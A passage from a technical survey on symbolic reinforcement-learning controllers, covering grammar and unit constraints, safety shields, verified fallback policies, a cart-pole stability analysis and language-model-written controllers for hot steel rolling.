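| Neural policy (PPO) | 17.0% | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| ProRL, untrained program | 31.1% | 28.7% | 18.9% |
| ProRL, 100 episodes | 13.6% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| ProRL, 10,000 episodes | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% |

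The vocabulary does not guarantee a good schedule, since an untrained program does worse than choosing rules at random. But ProRL trains on the same problem it is tested on and keeps the best program it finds, so some of its advantage may come from having 10,000 attempts. Comparing it with the best of 10,000 random programs would measure this effect. The dispatching rules are not essential either. On the smallest problems, a neural scheduler that builds complete schedules without them came within 6.5% of the best known results.

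The search also matters when the vocabulary consists of objects or predicates. DiffSES scored 20.2 with all its parts, 12.2 without gradient descent on the constants, and 6.4 without the teacher controlling the remaining actions during the search. NUDGE did worse when it accepted rules without guidance from a neural policy, even in the two games where it ended up with five times as many rules.

None of these studies varies the vocabulary and the form of the policy independently, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. For example, in a game about opening chests with keys of the same colour, NUDGE scored 5.63 after the colours changed, while the neural policy scored 0.83. The neural policy received the objects as input but had to learn relations such as "same colour" by itself. If a network that received the truth values of NUDGE's predicates adapted just as well, NUDGE's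 advantage would be due to the predicates that experts defined, not to its rules.

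## Restricting the search with grammars, types and physical units

A vocabulary determines which quantities an equation can use, but not how it may combine them. A search given the pole's angle and angular velocity can still add them, even though their units differ. Crochepierre and colleagues object that most methods for learning symbolic policies "do not include domain-related knowledge within the learning".

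These methods use some domain knowledge in their variables, starting programs and templates, but learning can discard it. PROPEL, for example, does not have to keep any term of the expert's controller. A stricter test of a method is which facts it can enforce on every policy it returns.

### Rules that mostly keep equations tidy

In deep symbolic policy, the program can block individual tokens while the network generates an equation. Petersen, Santiago and Landajuela (2021), at the same laboratory, developed this into a general framework in *Incorporating domain knowledge into neural-guided search via in situ priors and constraints*. The network gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Adding minus infinity to a token's score makes that token impossible, which is a hard constraint. Adding a finite number only makes it more or less likely,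 which is a soft constraint.

They tested several rules on the 12 standard expressions used for deep symbolic regression, with 20 runs each. The table shows how often the search recovered the exact expression with a trained network and with random sampling under the same rules.

| Rules | Trained network | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 14.2% |
| No function directly undoing another, as in log(exp(x)) | 57.9% | 13.3% |
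| Fixed order for the two sides of "+" and "×" | 71.7% | 22.5% |
| Soft preference for a certain length | 75.4% | 46.7% |
| No sine or cosine inside another | 83.3% | 21.3% |
| All of these and a maximum length | 84.2% | 52.9% |

Random sampling with all the rules does nearly as well as a trained network without any. Most of the rules, however, only tidy how expressions are written. Fixing the order of a sum, for example, excludes no functions, because a + b and b + a are the same function. The ban on nested sines does exclude some, and it helps as much as it does because none of the 12 targets contains a nested sine. It could do harm on another task, since useful equations can contain nested sines, as the evolved Hopper equation shown earlier does.

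The framework also includes a rule for units. If the result must be in kg² and the network has written "x ×", where x is in kilograms, the other factor must also be in kilograms. The program therefore blocks every token that cannot lead to that unit, such as a sine. Petersen and colleagues give no results for this rule, and all their experiments fit equations to data.

For any rule of this kind, the program must be able to work out the forbidden tokens from the part of the equation already written, and the rule must leave at least one token allowed. The range of an equation's output depends on the complete equation, so the framework cannot keep the output within given limits.

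### An expert's template

PIRL's template for the racing car contains real engineering knowledge. Verma and colleagues assumed that a car can drive well by switching between PID controllers, and they left the constants and the switching conditions to the search. In simplified form, the template is:

```
controller  =  c₁ × P + c₂ × I + c₃ × D
condition   =  weighted sum of sensor readings > 0,
               or two conditions joined by "and" or "or"
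program     =  controller,
               or "if condition then program else program"
```

P is the current deviation from a target, I is the sum of the last five deviations, and D is the latest change. Every program the search can build has this form, so the template is a hard constraint. It was also essential, because when Verma and colleagues removed it and searched their whole language, no program finished a lap on either track within the twelve-hour limit.

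PIRL is therefore a clear exception to the objection, which applies to "most" methods. Its language distinguishes a single reading from a series of readings, so a program cannot read a sixth value from a series of five. But it treats all readings alike, whatever their physical units. As a result, PIRL's published cart-pole program subtracts an angular velocity, in radians per second, from a sum of cart positions, in metres.

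### Types, penalties and grammars

Genetic programming has had ways to prevent such combinations since the 1990s. In David Montana's strongly typed genetic programming (1995), every operator declares a type for each input and for its output, and crossover may swap only branches of the same type. Hein and colleagues' crossover already applies this rule to numbers and true-or-false values. If each unit had its own type and "+" required two inputs of the same type, the search could not add the pole's angular velocity to the cart's velocity, as the first child in the earlier crossover example does.

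Keijzer and Babovic (1999) chose a soft constraint. Their dimensionally aware genetic programming lets the search build illegal equations but takes into account how far each one is from a legal unit when it computes the fitness. To see how such a distance could work, write each unit as powers of kilograms, metres and seconds:

| Quantity | kg | m | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Angular velocity | 0 | 0 | −1 |
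| Cart velocity | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Force | 1 | 1 | −2 |

An angle and an angular velocity differ by one power of seconds, so their sum is one step from being legal. An angle used as a force is four steps away. If each step lowers fitness by five points, an equation one step away still wins if its return is six points higher than the best legal equation's. This allows for mistakes in the rules when the experts are unsure of them, but as Crochepierre and colleagues point out, it cannot ensure that the final equation is legal.

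Whigham's grammar-guided genetic programming (1995) can ensure it. A grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols, and the search can build only what the rules generate. The grammar is context-free, which means that a rule may replace its symbol wherever it occurs, whatever surrounds it. Crochepierre and colleagues wrote such a grammar for predicting the noise of a wing section in a wind tunnel. Its central rules are as follows, with vertical bars between the alternatives:

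```
number    →  number × number | cos(angle) | sin(angle)
             | distance / distance | velocity / velocity | time / time
velocity  →  velocity ± velocity | distance / time | U
distance  →  distance ± distance | velocity × time | abs(distance) | δ | c
time      →  distance / velocity | 1 / f
```

U is the air speed, c is the length of the wing section from front to back, δ is the thickness of a layer of slowed air along its surface, f is the sound frequency, and the angle is the tilt of the wing. The grammar has no rule that adds a distance to a velocity, so it cannot generate an equation that does.

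The grammar needs a separate symbol for every unit, but multiplication can produce an unlimited number of units. This grammar has no symbol for an area or an acceleration, so such quantities can be used only if they can be rearranged into products and ratios of the units it has.

### Grammar rules as actions

Crochepierre and colleagues combine a grammar with a network that writes equations. Their method is called RBG2-SR, for reinforcement-based grammar-guided symbolic regression. The network chooses a grammar rule at each step, where the network in deep symbolic regression chooses a token:

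1. Begin with the grammar's start symbol.
2. Find the rules that can replace the first open symbol. Mask all other rules by giving them a very low score before the softmax, so that their probability is practically zero.
3. Let the network assign probabilities to the remaining rules, and draw one. The network's inputs include the open symbol, the depth in the tree and the rules chosen so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no open symbols are left, with a limit of 50 choices.
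5. Compare the equation's outputs with the recorded data and compute the reward.
6. Train the network on the best equations in each batch, using the risk-seeking gradient.

The reward is zero until the equation is complete. It is then

R = 1/(1 + MSE)

where the mean squared error, MSE, is the average of the squared differences between the equation's outputs and the recorded values. A perfect fit earns 1, and an MSE of 13 earns 0.07.

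For example, here is how the noise grammar can produce the ratio U/(c × f), which appears in the equation the method found. The full grammar has 26 rules.

| Step | Symbol to replace | Legal rules | Rule chosen | Expression so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | number | 6 | velocity / velocity | velocity / velocity |
| 2 | velocity | 3 | U | U / velocity |
| 3 | velocity | 3 | distance / time | U / (distance / time) |
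| 4 | distance | 5 | c | U / (c / time) |
| 5 | time | 2 | 1 / f | U / (c / (1 / f)) |

The result simplifies to U/(c × f). U is in metres per second, c in metres and f in units of 1/second, so the units cancel and leave a pure number, as the grammar requires. If all legal rules are equally likely, the probability of this sequence is 1/(6 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2), or 1 in 540. The inverse of this ratio is a Strouhal number, which engineers use to compare sounds and vibrations in flows of different sizes and speeds.

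### What the experiments measured

In the first experiment, Crochepierre and colleagues fitted equations to data from 34 standard test functions. They left one function out of the comparison because every method failed on it. Over 30 runs per function, RBG2-SR was better than two other methods on 22 of the remaining 33 functions, equal to the best on seven and worse on four. It found the exact expression in every run on four functions.

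RBG2-SR was compared with two other methods that use grammars, genetic programming in Whigham's style and GB-LGP, an evolutionary method that adjusts the probabilities of the grammar's rules. All three searched the same general-purpose grammar, which has no units. The 22 wins therefore show that RBG2-SR searches a grammar well, but they don't test whether domain knowledge helps.

The noise experiment is more relevant. It compares RBG2-SR with both rivals and with two methods that don't use a grammar, deep symbolic regression and fast function extraction (FFX). FFX fits a weighted sum of many ready-made terms. Complexity is the number of operations and inputs in the equation.

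| Method | Grammar with units | Mean squared error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep symbolic regression | no | 239.2 | 10 |
| GB-LGP | yes | 35.6 | 24 |
| Grammar-guided genetic programming | yes | 19.5 | 22 |
| RBG2-SR | yes | 13.0 | 32 |
| FFX | no | 10.3 | about 140 |

Always predicting the average noise level would give an error of about 47, as the published scores imply. RBG2-SR's error is 26% higher than that of FFX, with less than a quarter of the complexity (the text of the paper gives 36 instead of 32). FFX also adds up terms with different units. The equation from RBG2-SR is

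noise level = 83.85 − 10 × log₁₀(U/(c·f) + U²/(f²·c·δ)) / (1 + c·δ·f²/U²)

In the published version, the second term of the sum is outside the logarithm. The grammar cannot produce that, so a bracket is probably misplaced, and it has been moved in the formula above.

It is hard to tell how much the units contributed, because the grammar also offers the form "constant minus ten times a logarithm". Crochepierre and colleagues took this form from earlier studies of the same data, and all three grammar-based methods ended up with it. The equation from deep symbolic regression has no fitted constant, which may explain why it does worse than the average. A cleaner test would run RBG2-SR twice, once with the published grammar and once with a single symbol in place of "distance", "velocity" and "time". The two grammars would differ only in whether they enforce units.

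The experiment also shows a gap in the grammar, whose top-level rules allow the logarithm of a quantity with a unit if the equation first divides the quantity by a constant. The equation from grammar-guided genetic programming takes the logarithm of a number of seconds, and the one from GB-LGP takes the logarithm of a number of metres. Both are consistent only if an unwritten constant of 1 has the matching unit. The grammar cannot distinguish degrees from radians either, because both are pure numbers. The data list the wing's tilt in degrees, whereas most software computes cosines from radians.

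These equations predict values in a fixed table and don't control anything. Crochepierre and colleagues list policies that follow expert grammars as future work. Learning such policies would require only a small change to the method. The reward would become the average return, as it did when deep symbolic regression became deep symbolic policy, and the grammar and masks could stay the same. But the search would have to run episodes for every equation, so testing two million equations, the budget in the first experiment, would take far more computation.

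Later work has taken up parts of the idea. *Finding path and cycle counting formulae in graphs with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Piquenot, Bérar and colleagues, 2024) also uses reinforcement learning within a context-free grammar, but its formulas count paths and loops in networks of points. Orhand and Ayadi (2025) work on policies and aim to use an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they relate, to guide the learning of readable rules.

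### Units on the cart-pole

The two-term policy shows how much depends on what a unit check assumes about constants:

force = 10 × angle + angular velocity

If constants are pure numbers, the equation is illegal because it adds radians to radians per second and because its result is not in newtons. The second problem affects every policy that uses only the four state variables, since a newton is a kilogram-metre per second squared and the units of position, angle and velocity do not include kilograms. A strict check would therefore reject every force equation for this task, including the engineers' linear quadratic regulator. A network generating equations under this rule would eventually have no legal token left.

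If constants may have any unit, the check has almost no effect. The two-term equation is then legal, but so is every other linear rule, because each constant can take whatever unit its term needs. The sine of a velocity is also legal if a constant first converts the velocity to a pure number. The check still rejects a bare sum such as "angular velocity + cart velocity", but the search can make it legal by multiplying one term by a constant of 1 with a suitable unit.

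A better option is to give the search the machine's physical properties and keep all other constants as pure numbers. Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, works this out for a pendulum. The theorem in the title states that a physical relationship can be rewritten in terms of pure numbers, usually with one variable fewer for each independent unit. Girard divides the torque by m·g·l, where m is the pendulum's mass, g is gravity and l is its length. He divides the angular velocity by √(g/l), which is also in "per second". The same approach works for the cart-pole. With W for the combined weight of cart and pole, a linear policy becomes

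force = W × (k₁ × angle + k₂ × angular velocity/√(g/l) + k₃ × position/l + k₄ × velocity/√(g·l))

All four k are pure numbers. For the cart and pole from the section on copying, W is 10.8 newtons and √(g/l) is 3.13 per second. The teacher there used 12 × angle + angular velocity, which becomes

force = W × (1.11 × angle + 0.29 × angular velocity/√(g/l))

This form lets an engineer see from k₁ whether the policy pushes hard enough. The force has to exceed the angle times the weight, so k₁ must be greater than 1 whatever the machine weighs. The teacher's k₁ is 1.11, which meets this condition, but the two-term policy's is 0.93, which is too low.

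### One policy for machines of different sizes

The unit-free form also shows how to adapt the policy to a different machine. Suppose the cart and pole are twice as heavy and the pole is four times as long. The weight doubles to 21.6 newtons and √(g/l) halves to 1.57 per second, so the policy becomes

force = 24 × angle + 4 × angular velocity

The original factor of 12 would be much too small here, since the heavier machine needs at least 21.6 newtons per radian.

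Girard proves that this kind of transfer is exact, even for a neural network or a table of numbers, if the two tasks are the same apart from scale. For the cart-pole, the pole must have the same share of the total weight on both machines. The larger machine also needs a motor with twice the maximum force, a track four times as long and twice as much time between decisions, and its reward must scale in the same way.

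To test the theorem, Girard computed the best controllers for nine pendulum tasks in three groups. Within each group, the pendulums differed in mass or length, but the torque limit and the penalty for deviations stayed in the same proportion to gravity. After rescaling, the controllers in each group matched, apart from small errors due to the computing grid. The proportions do not always have to agree exactly. For example, changing the torque limit makes no difference if it is so high that the controller hardly reaches it.

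For a single machine, however, the unit-free form does not exclude any linear policy. The weight and length are fixed, so a suitable choice of k₁ to k₄ gives any linear rule that was possible before, though with a longer equation. The unit rule narrows the search only if the constants come from a short list, longer equations carry a penalty, or one policy has to work on several machines. A manufacturer with turbines of many sizes would therefore gain more from the rule than the operator of a single plant.

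Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, tested unit-free variables on a learned cart-pole policy. Their policy is a small neural network, but the inputs and output of an equation would be converted in the same way. They trained it in a world model for a pole 1 metre long with a mass of 0.1 kilograms, then changed the length and mass without retraining. It succeeded on a much wider range of poles than a policy trained on ordinary variables. They counted an attempt as successful if the system was nearly motionless at the end, which would include a pole hanging straight down, but the unit-free policy's return also stayed near its best over a wider range of poles.

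The approach requires someone to measure the new pole and enter its length and mass, and the conversions can also go wrong. Charvet and colleagues' printed formulas multiply the angular velocity by √(g/l) instead of dividing by it, so the result has units of "per second squared" when it should have none. The conversion for the cart's velocity also gives a result with units. These may only be printing errors, but an automatic unit check would have caught both.

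### What a grammar can guarantee about signs

Units do not determine signs. A policy with a k₁ of −1.11 passes every unit check and pushes the cart the wrong way. A grammar can rule this out by combining only expressions that rise when the pole leans or turns further to the right:

```
rising  →  rising + rising | positive number × rising | tanh(rising)
           | angle | angular velocity
```

Adding two increasing expressions, or multiplying one by a positive constant, gives another increasing expression. Applying tanh does too, because tanh increases everywhere. So under every policy from this grammar, if the pole leans further right and nothing else changes, the push to the right never gets weaker. This holds in all states, including those never reached in simulation.

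One limitation is that the grammar cannot allow variables to be multiplied together, because a product can fall as one of its variables rises. The square of the angle, for example, falls as the angle rises from −1 to 0. The grammar also cannot ensure that the push is strong enough, because it allows a factor of 10 as well as a factor of 12. The strength needed depends on how the cart and pole move, so it has to be checked separately.

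### What a wrong grammar costs

If an expert is wrong, a hard constraint can prevent the search from finding the correct controller. Suppose an engineer adds to the grammar the seemingly obvious rule that a cart to the right of the middle must be pushed left. The correct controller first pushes the cart further right, so the search can no longer build it. The search would probably return a policy that gives position a tiny coefficient or ignores it, and the cart would drift.

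If a rule is mistaken, the search can still choose a policy that breaks it when the rule is a soft constraint and the policy's return is high enough. A hard constraint excludes all such policies, so a longer search does not help, and the results do not reveal the mistake because every candidate obeys the rule.

Omissions from the grammar have a similar effect. The general-purpose grammar in Crochepierre and colleagues' first experiment has no decimal constants, although at least four of the test functions need them. One of these is 0.3·x·sin(2πx), which RBG2-SR could only approximate, however long it trained.

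How much a missing rule costs depends on the task. Verma and colleagues tried their racing template without "if", so that a single PID controller had to do all the steering and another all the accelerating:

| Programs allowed | Lap time on CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language, no template | no program finished | no program finished |
| Template without "if" | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
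| Full template | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |

With the narrower template, the controller was almost as fast on the first track and about six seconds slower on the second. The published acceleration program for Aalborg helps explain why the difference is so small. Its only condition raises the target engine speed from 0.40 to 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and everything else stays the same. In this case, a template that was too narrow did far less harm than having no template, because the whole language was too large to search.

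Crochepierre and colleagues acknowledge that writing a grammar also takes time. They suggest generating grammars automatically from existing descriptions of a field, though any errors in those descriptions would become hard constraints too.

One safeguard is to test each piece of knowledge before enforcing it. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (2026), a talk at the RL4AA'26 workshop on reinforcement learning for particle accelerators, presents LEGIBLE, a method that does this for trained policies. It extracts rules about which decisions a policy makes or avoids, uses domain knowledge to generalise them, and measures whether enforcing each general rule improves the policy's performance. An improvement reveals a situation that the policy had not learned to handle.

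Engineers could test a grammar in a similar way by running the search with and without each rule. If the return rises sharply without a rule, the rule may be wrong. But the search may instead have found an equation that breaks the rule and exploits an error in the simulator, so engineers should compare the two policies on the real machine, or at least on a second world model, before discarding the rule.

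## Enforcing and proving limits on what the controller does

A grammar fixes the form of a policy, but safety depends on how the policy and the machine behave together, so an expression the grammar allows can work in one setup and fail in another. The two-term policy 10 × angle + angular velocity is too weak to hold up the pole in the earlier examples if its output is used directly as the force in newtons. In a common continuous version of the task, the simulator multiplies the output by 30 to get the force, and the same policy holds the same pole up easily.

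Limits on behaviour therefore require some knowledge of the machine as well as the policy. Engineers can penalise violations, bias the learning towards safe actions, forbid single actions, override the policy when it is about to cause harm, or prove in advance that it never will. Stronger guarantees require more knowledge of how the machine responds.

### Penalties and advice

A penalty is a soft constraint. Suppose a crash loses 100 points, and a shortcut earns 2 extra points but causes a crash once in 100 runs. On average, the shortcut earns two points per run and loses one, so a policy that maximises the return will take it. A large enough penalty reverses this, but the agent still has to crash during training to learn about it. Large penalties can also hinder learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a robot to visit places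 on a grid in a set order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb. With large penalties for unsafe moves, the robot never earned as much reward as it did with ordinary penalties.

Experts can also tell the learner which actions look promising. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, use logical rules such as "operate a locked door if you carry a key of the same colour" to guide a neural policy. In one version of their method, the rules change the probabilities from which the program draws each action. The program multiplies the probability of every recommended action by

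1 + λ·ε

and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The confidence λ is at most 1, and ε falls to zero during training. At full strength, the weight of a recommended action doubles, so a probability of 10% becomes 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. The other version leaves the choice of actions alone and adds a term to the training loss that draws the network towards the rules.

The rules came from small versions of each task, and Murari and colleagues reused them unchanged in larger ones. On a 16-by-16 grid with four keys, only the version that changes the probabilities came close to the best possible score. The version with the extra loss term started more slowly but finished highest on the two harder tasks in a simulated office. That version did worse than ordinary training in a task about touching coloured balls in the right order, once there were two sequences to complete. For comparison,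 the researchers also trained an agent with the same rules turned into bonuses and penalties, and it earned nothing on the grid with four keys.

Because the advice fades out, a mistaken rule does little lasting damage. But the finished controller is a neural network that can break any rule. Murari and colleagues note that complete confidence in the rules would amount to shielding, which they avoid because incomplete rules would then block useful actions.

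### Why a mask has to look ahead

An action mask removes forbidden actions from the policy's choices. Clipping does the same for continuous actions. If the program clips every force to between −10 and +10 newtons, no policy can exceed that limit, whatever its equation. This hard constraint requires no model of the machine because it concerns only the action.

Limits on the state are harder to enforce, as Alshiekh and colleagues show with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The controller opens and closes a valve that lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second while open. Up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

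The mask must forbid opening the valve above 93 litres, not just when the tank is full, because up to 6 litres can flow in before the valve may close again. If the policy opened the valve at 97 litres, the tank could overflow. The mask must also keep the valve open below 4 litres, because a tank with 3 litres could run dry during the three seconds that the valve must stay closed.

### Shields

For a tank, an engineer can work out these thresholds by hand. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues computes them for more complicated systems and puts them into a shield, a program that stops the policy from taking unsafe actions:

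1. Engineers write the safety requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the level is always above 0". They also supply a coarse model of how the machine may respond to each action.
2. A program turns both into a game. The controller chooses actions, and the machine may respond in any way the model allows. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
3. The program finds the winning states, from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, however the machine responds.
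4. The shield allows an action only if every possible response leads to another winning state.

Every winning state has at least one such action, so the shield never blocks every action. It blocks an action only if the model contains some series of responses after which nothing could prevent a violation.

A shield can sit before the policy and mask unsafe actions, or sit after it and replace them. The second arrangement also works for a finished policy, including a symbolic one, but it makes policies that learn behind a shield harder to interpret. When the shield replaces an action, the learner can either penalize the proposed action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If the proposed action gets the credit, the policy has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. A learned rule list for the tank could then contain "open the valve above 95 litres", which is harmless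 only because the shield always blocks it, so an engineer has to read the policy and the shield together. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must stay active after training in both cases, since a penalty does not guarantee that the policy has unlearned every unsafe action.

Computing a shield took two seconds or less for the tank, the grids and a simulated car that drives around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the score stayed about the same.

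The shield's protection lasts only while the real machine behaves as the model allows. If the machine does something the model excludes, the game counts as won for the controller, and the shield allows every action from then on. Engineers could treat such a mismatch as an alarm and switch the machine to a safe mode.

A worst-case shield also treats rare and common responses alike, so it doesn't help when some risk is unavoidable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) instead concerns guarantees about probabilities.

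### A symbolic shield that improves with the policy

A shield computed before training can restrict a policy more than it needs to. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present REVEL, which updates the shield as the policy learns and handles continuous actions. Its controller combines a neural policy f, a symbolic fallback policy g, and a set of states φ:

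action = f(s) if every possible next state is in φ, otherwise g(s)

The set φ contains all starting states and no unsafe ones. If the machine is in φ and follows the fallback policy, it will still be in φ after the next step, even if it responds in the worst way the model allows. It therefore stays in φ at every later step. Such a set is called an inductive invariant.

Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall, driving towards it at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, so φ consists of the states in which at least that distance remains. The neural policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. That would leave the car moving at 10.2 metres per second with 10.99 metres left, and it would need 10.4 metres to stop, so the controller allows the acceleration. A second such step would leave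 9.96 metres when the car needs 10.8, so the fallback policy takes over and brakes.

REVEL starts with a fallback policy that engineers have written by hand and proved safe. It then repeats three steps:

1. Train a neural network to imitate the fallback policy.
2. Improve the network by gradient descent, with the safety check in place.
3. Fit a new fallback policy to the improved controller, and accept it only with a proof.

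This extends PROPEL, which follows a similar cycle without requiring a proof. The new fallback policy divides the states into regions and uses one linear formula in each. To prove a formula safe, the program tracks a box of states, computing at each step a new box that is certain to contain every state the system could reach next. If no box contains an unsafe state, the formula is safe. The boxes are usually larger than necessary, so the test rejects some safe formulas, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

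Fitting the constants uses the same idea. The program finds a range around the current constants in which every formula is safe, takes a gradient step, and moves any constant that has left the range back to its edge. The program never has to verify the network. Existing tools had failed to verify any of the networks from these tests within half an hour.

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two neural algorithms on ten tasks. DDPG received a penalty for each safety violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed for safe learning. Both broke the safety rules on eight of the tasks. The table shows the average number of violations per training run and the computing time for REVEL on six of the ten tasks.

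| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL, network updates | REVEL, shield updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 min | 89 min |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 min | 213 min |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 72 min | 464 min |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22.4 | 73 min | 265 min |

REVEL's proofs rule out violations if the worst-case model covers everything the real system can do. REVEL performed similarly to DDPG or better on seven of the ten tasks. It also outperformed a version with a fixed shield on four, by a wide margin on the mountain car and the noisy road. In the cruise-control task, where a car follows another as closely as it can, DDPG and CPO braked too late and crashed. The version with the fixed shield braked early, while REVEL got closer to the lead car before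 slowing down.

The researchers built the worst-case models by hand from the physics of each task, using straight lines to bound every curved function above and below. Building such a model may be the hardest part for a real plant, and Anderson and colleagues name the fixed model as a limitation. They also warn that people may trust a system too much if the environment or the safety property is badly specified. The finished controller still contains a neural network, so only its limits and its fallback policy are readable.

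### What VIPER's proofs cover

If the whole policy is symbolic, engineers can try to prove properties of the policy itself, as Bastani and colleagues did for VIPER's decision trees. A tree consists of comparisons and simple outputs, which suit solvers such as Z3. Z3 searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. To prove that a tree is safe, the researchers use Z3 to show that there is no starting state from which the tree fails.

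They tried this on a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces without losing energy, and its vertical speed stays between 1 and 2 units per step on a screen 20 units high. They only need to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again.

The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a counterexample. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues could fix this either by adding one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle changes the machine and not the policy, which engineers can also do in practice. The researchers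 could not prove anything similar for the original Atari game because they had no equations for it.

Their proof for the single-test tree that moves the cart to the right is weaker. Z3 proved that the pole stays up for only ten steps, a twentieth of an episode, if all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the true motion.

Another property, robustness, can be checked without a model of the game. For five random states in Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs can change before the tree chooses a different action, which took just under three seconds per state. For a neural policy, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. A robustness check shows that small errors in the inputs would not change the action, but the action could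 still be a bad one.

Stability is a stronger requirement. A controller is stable if the system returns to its target from every state in some region around that target. The tree trained to balance the pole in place and its neural teacher both earned the full 200 points without being stable, because the score only requires the pole to stay up. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree, with a form of the linear quadratic regulator as its teacher and a linear formula at each leaf.

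To prove stability, they looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the controller runs, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Their program found one in 3.9 seconds. The function covers every state in which all four variables are between −0.03 and 0.03, so the pole may lean by up to 1.7 degrees. The target is zero for all four variables, so the cart must also return to the middle.

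This proof has two gaps. It approximates the physics with a polynomial but doesn't bound the error. It also treats the tree as if it always used the formula that applies at the target. This is valid if the system never crosses into a part of the tree with a different formula, but the published argument only checks where the system starts.

### Is the two-term equation stable?

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* makes a stability claim about its own cart-pole policy, 10 × angle + angular velocity. The analysis is short enough to repeat. Zucker, in *Checkin out the OpenAI Baselines*, prints code for a continuous cart-pole with the masses and length given earlier, a force factor of 30 and steps of 0.02 seconds. The policy then applies this force:

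force = 300 × angle + 30 × angular velocity

For small angles, the equations of motion give

angular acceleration = 15.8 × angle − 1.463 × force

The first term is gravity, which tips the pole further, and the second is the effect of the push. Inserting the force gives

angular acceleration = −423 × angle − 43.9 × angular velocity

Solutions of such an equation grow or shrink like e^(λt), where the possible values of λ, the eigenvalues, satisfy

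λ² + 43.9λ + 423 = 0

The solutions are −29.6 and −14.3, the same as the published values. Both are negative, so a small lean dies out, and even its slower part shrinks to about a third every 0.07 seconds. The number 423 is 1.463 × 300 − 15.8, where 300 is the force factor. This expression is positive only if the force factor is above 15.8/1.463, or 10.8 newtons per radian, the minimum push from the start of the analysis of copied policies.

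But the system has four state variables and therefore four eigenvalues. The policy ignores the cart's position and velocity, which don't affect the pole's motion either, so the other two eigenvalues are zero. The standard theorem for deriving stability from eigenvalues requires all of them to have a negative real part, so it proves that the pole is stable but not that the whole system is.

The cart can drift. If the cart and pole start at rest with the pole leaning 0.05 radians, the policy brings the pole upright in less than half a second and leaves the cart rolling at about 0.05 metres per second. Nothing slows the cart down, so it reaches the 2.4-metre limit after about 47 seconds. An episode of 1,000 steps lasts only 20 seconds, during which the cart moves about a metre, so the policy still gets the full score.

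Two more terms solve the problem:

output = 10 × angle + angular velocity + 0.1 × position + 0.5 × cart velocity

All four eigenvalues now have negative real parts. The slowest are at −0.26, so the cart's distance from the middle shrinks to about a third every four seconds. The analysis also confirms the counterintuitive sign of the position term. With this force factor, the product of the four eigenvalues is 430 times the position coefficient. If that coefficient is negative, so is the product, which means at least one eigenvalue is positive and the system is unstable. Every stable linear policy for this cart must therefore push right when the cart is too far right, other things being equal.

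These results hold for small deviations. The motor can supply at most 30 newtons, and the original policy already reaches that limit at a lean of 0.1 radians.

### Rolling steel with masks, penalties and proofs

Siboni and colleagues combined most of these tools in a study of hot steel rolling. They used a language model to write programs that control a simulated rolling process, in which rollers flatten a hot slab in up to 25 passes. Before each pass, the program sets how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The steel should end up with the right thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of the metal's crystals, which affects its strength).

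Domain knowledge enters through the prompt and through limits on the rolling process. The prompt describes the metallurgy of this type of steel and includes the source code of the simulator's interface and of the reward. A mask limits the thickness that one pass may remove to the smallest of the mill's limit, 70% of the current thickness, and the distance to the target. The simulator enforces this mask regardless of what the program outputs. Exceeding the limits on the rollers' force and torque only incurs a penalty.

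The researchers ran 52 searches with 730 rounds of writing and testing in total, nearly all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half of the searches found their best program by the fourth round, but only one found the best program overall. The researchers wrote the simple comparison program themselves. It removes 80% of the permitted thickness until the target is close, always waits ten seconds, and chooses the speed from a short table of temperature errors.

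| | Hand-written program | Best program from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the 8 jobs used in the search | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| Reward on 81 test jobs | 46.7 | 60.9 |
| Average temperature error | 38.8 °C | 7.7 °C |
| Average grain size error | 7.8 µm | 6.3 µm |
| Force limit exceeded | 3 times | 2 times |
| Torque limit exceeded | 1 time | 11 times |

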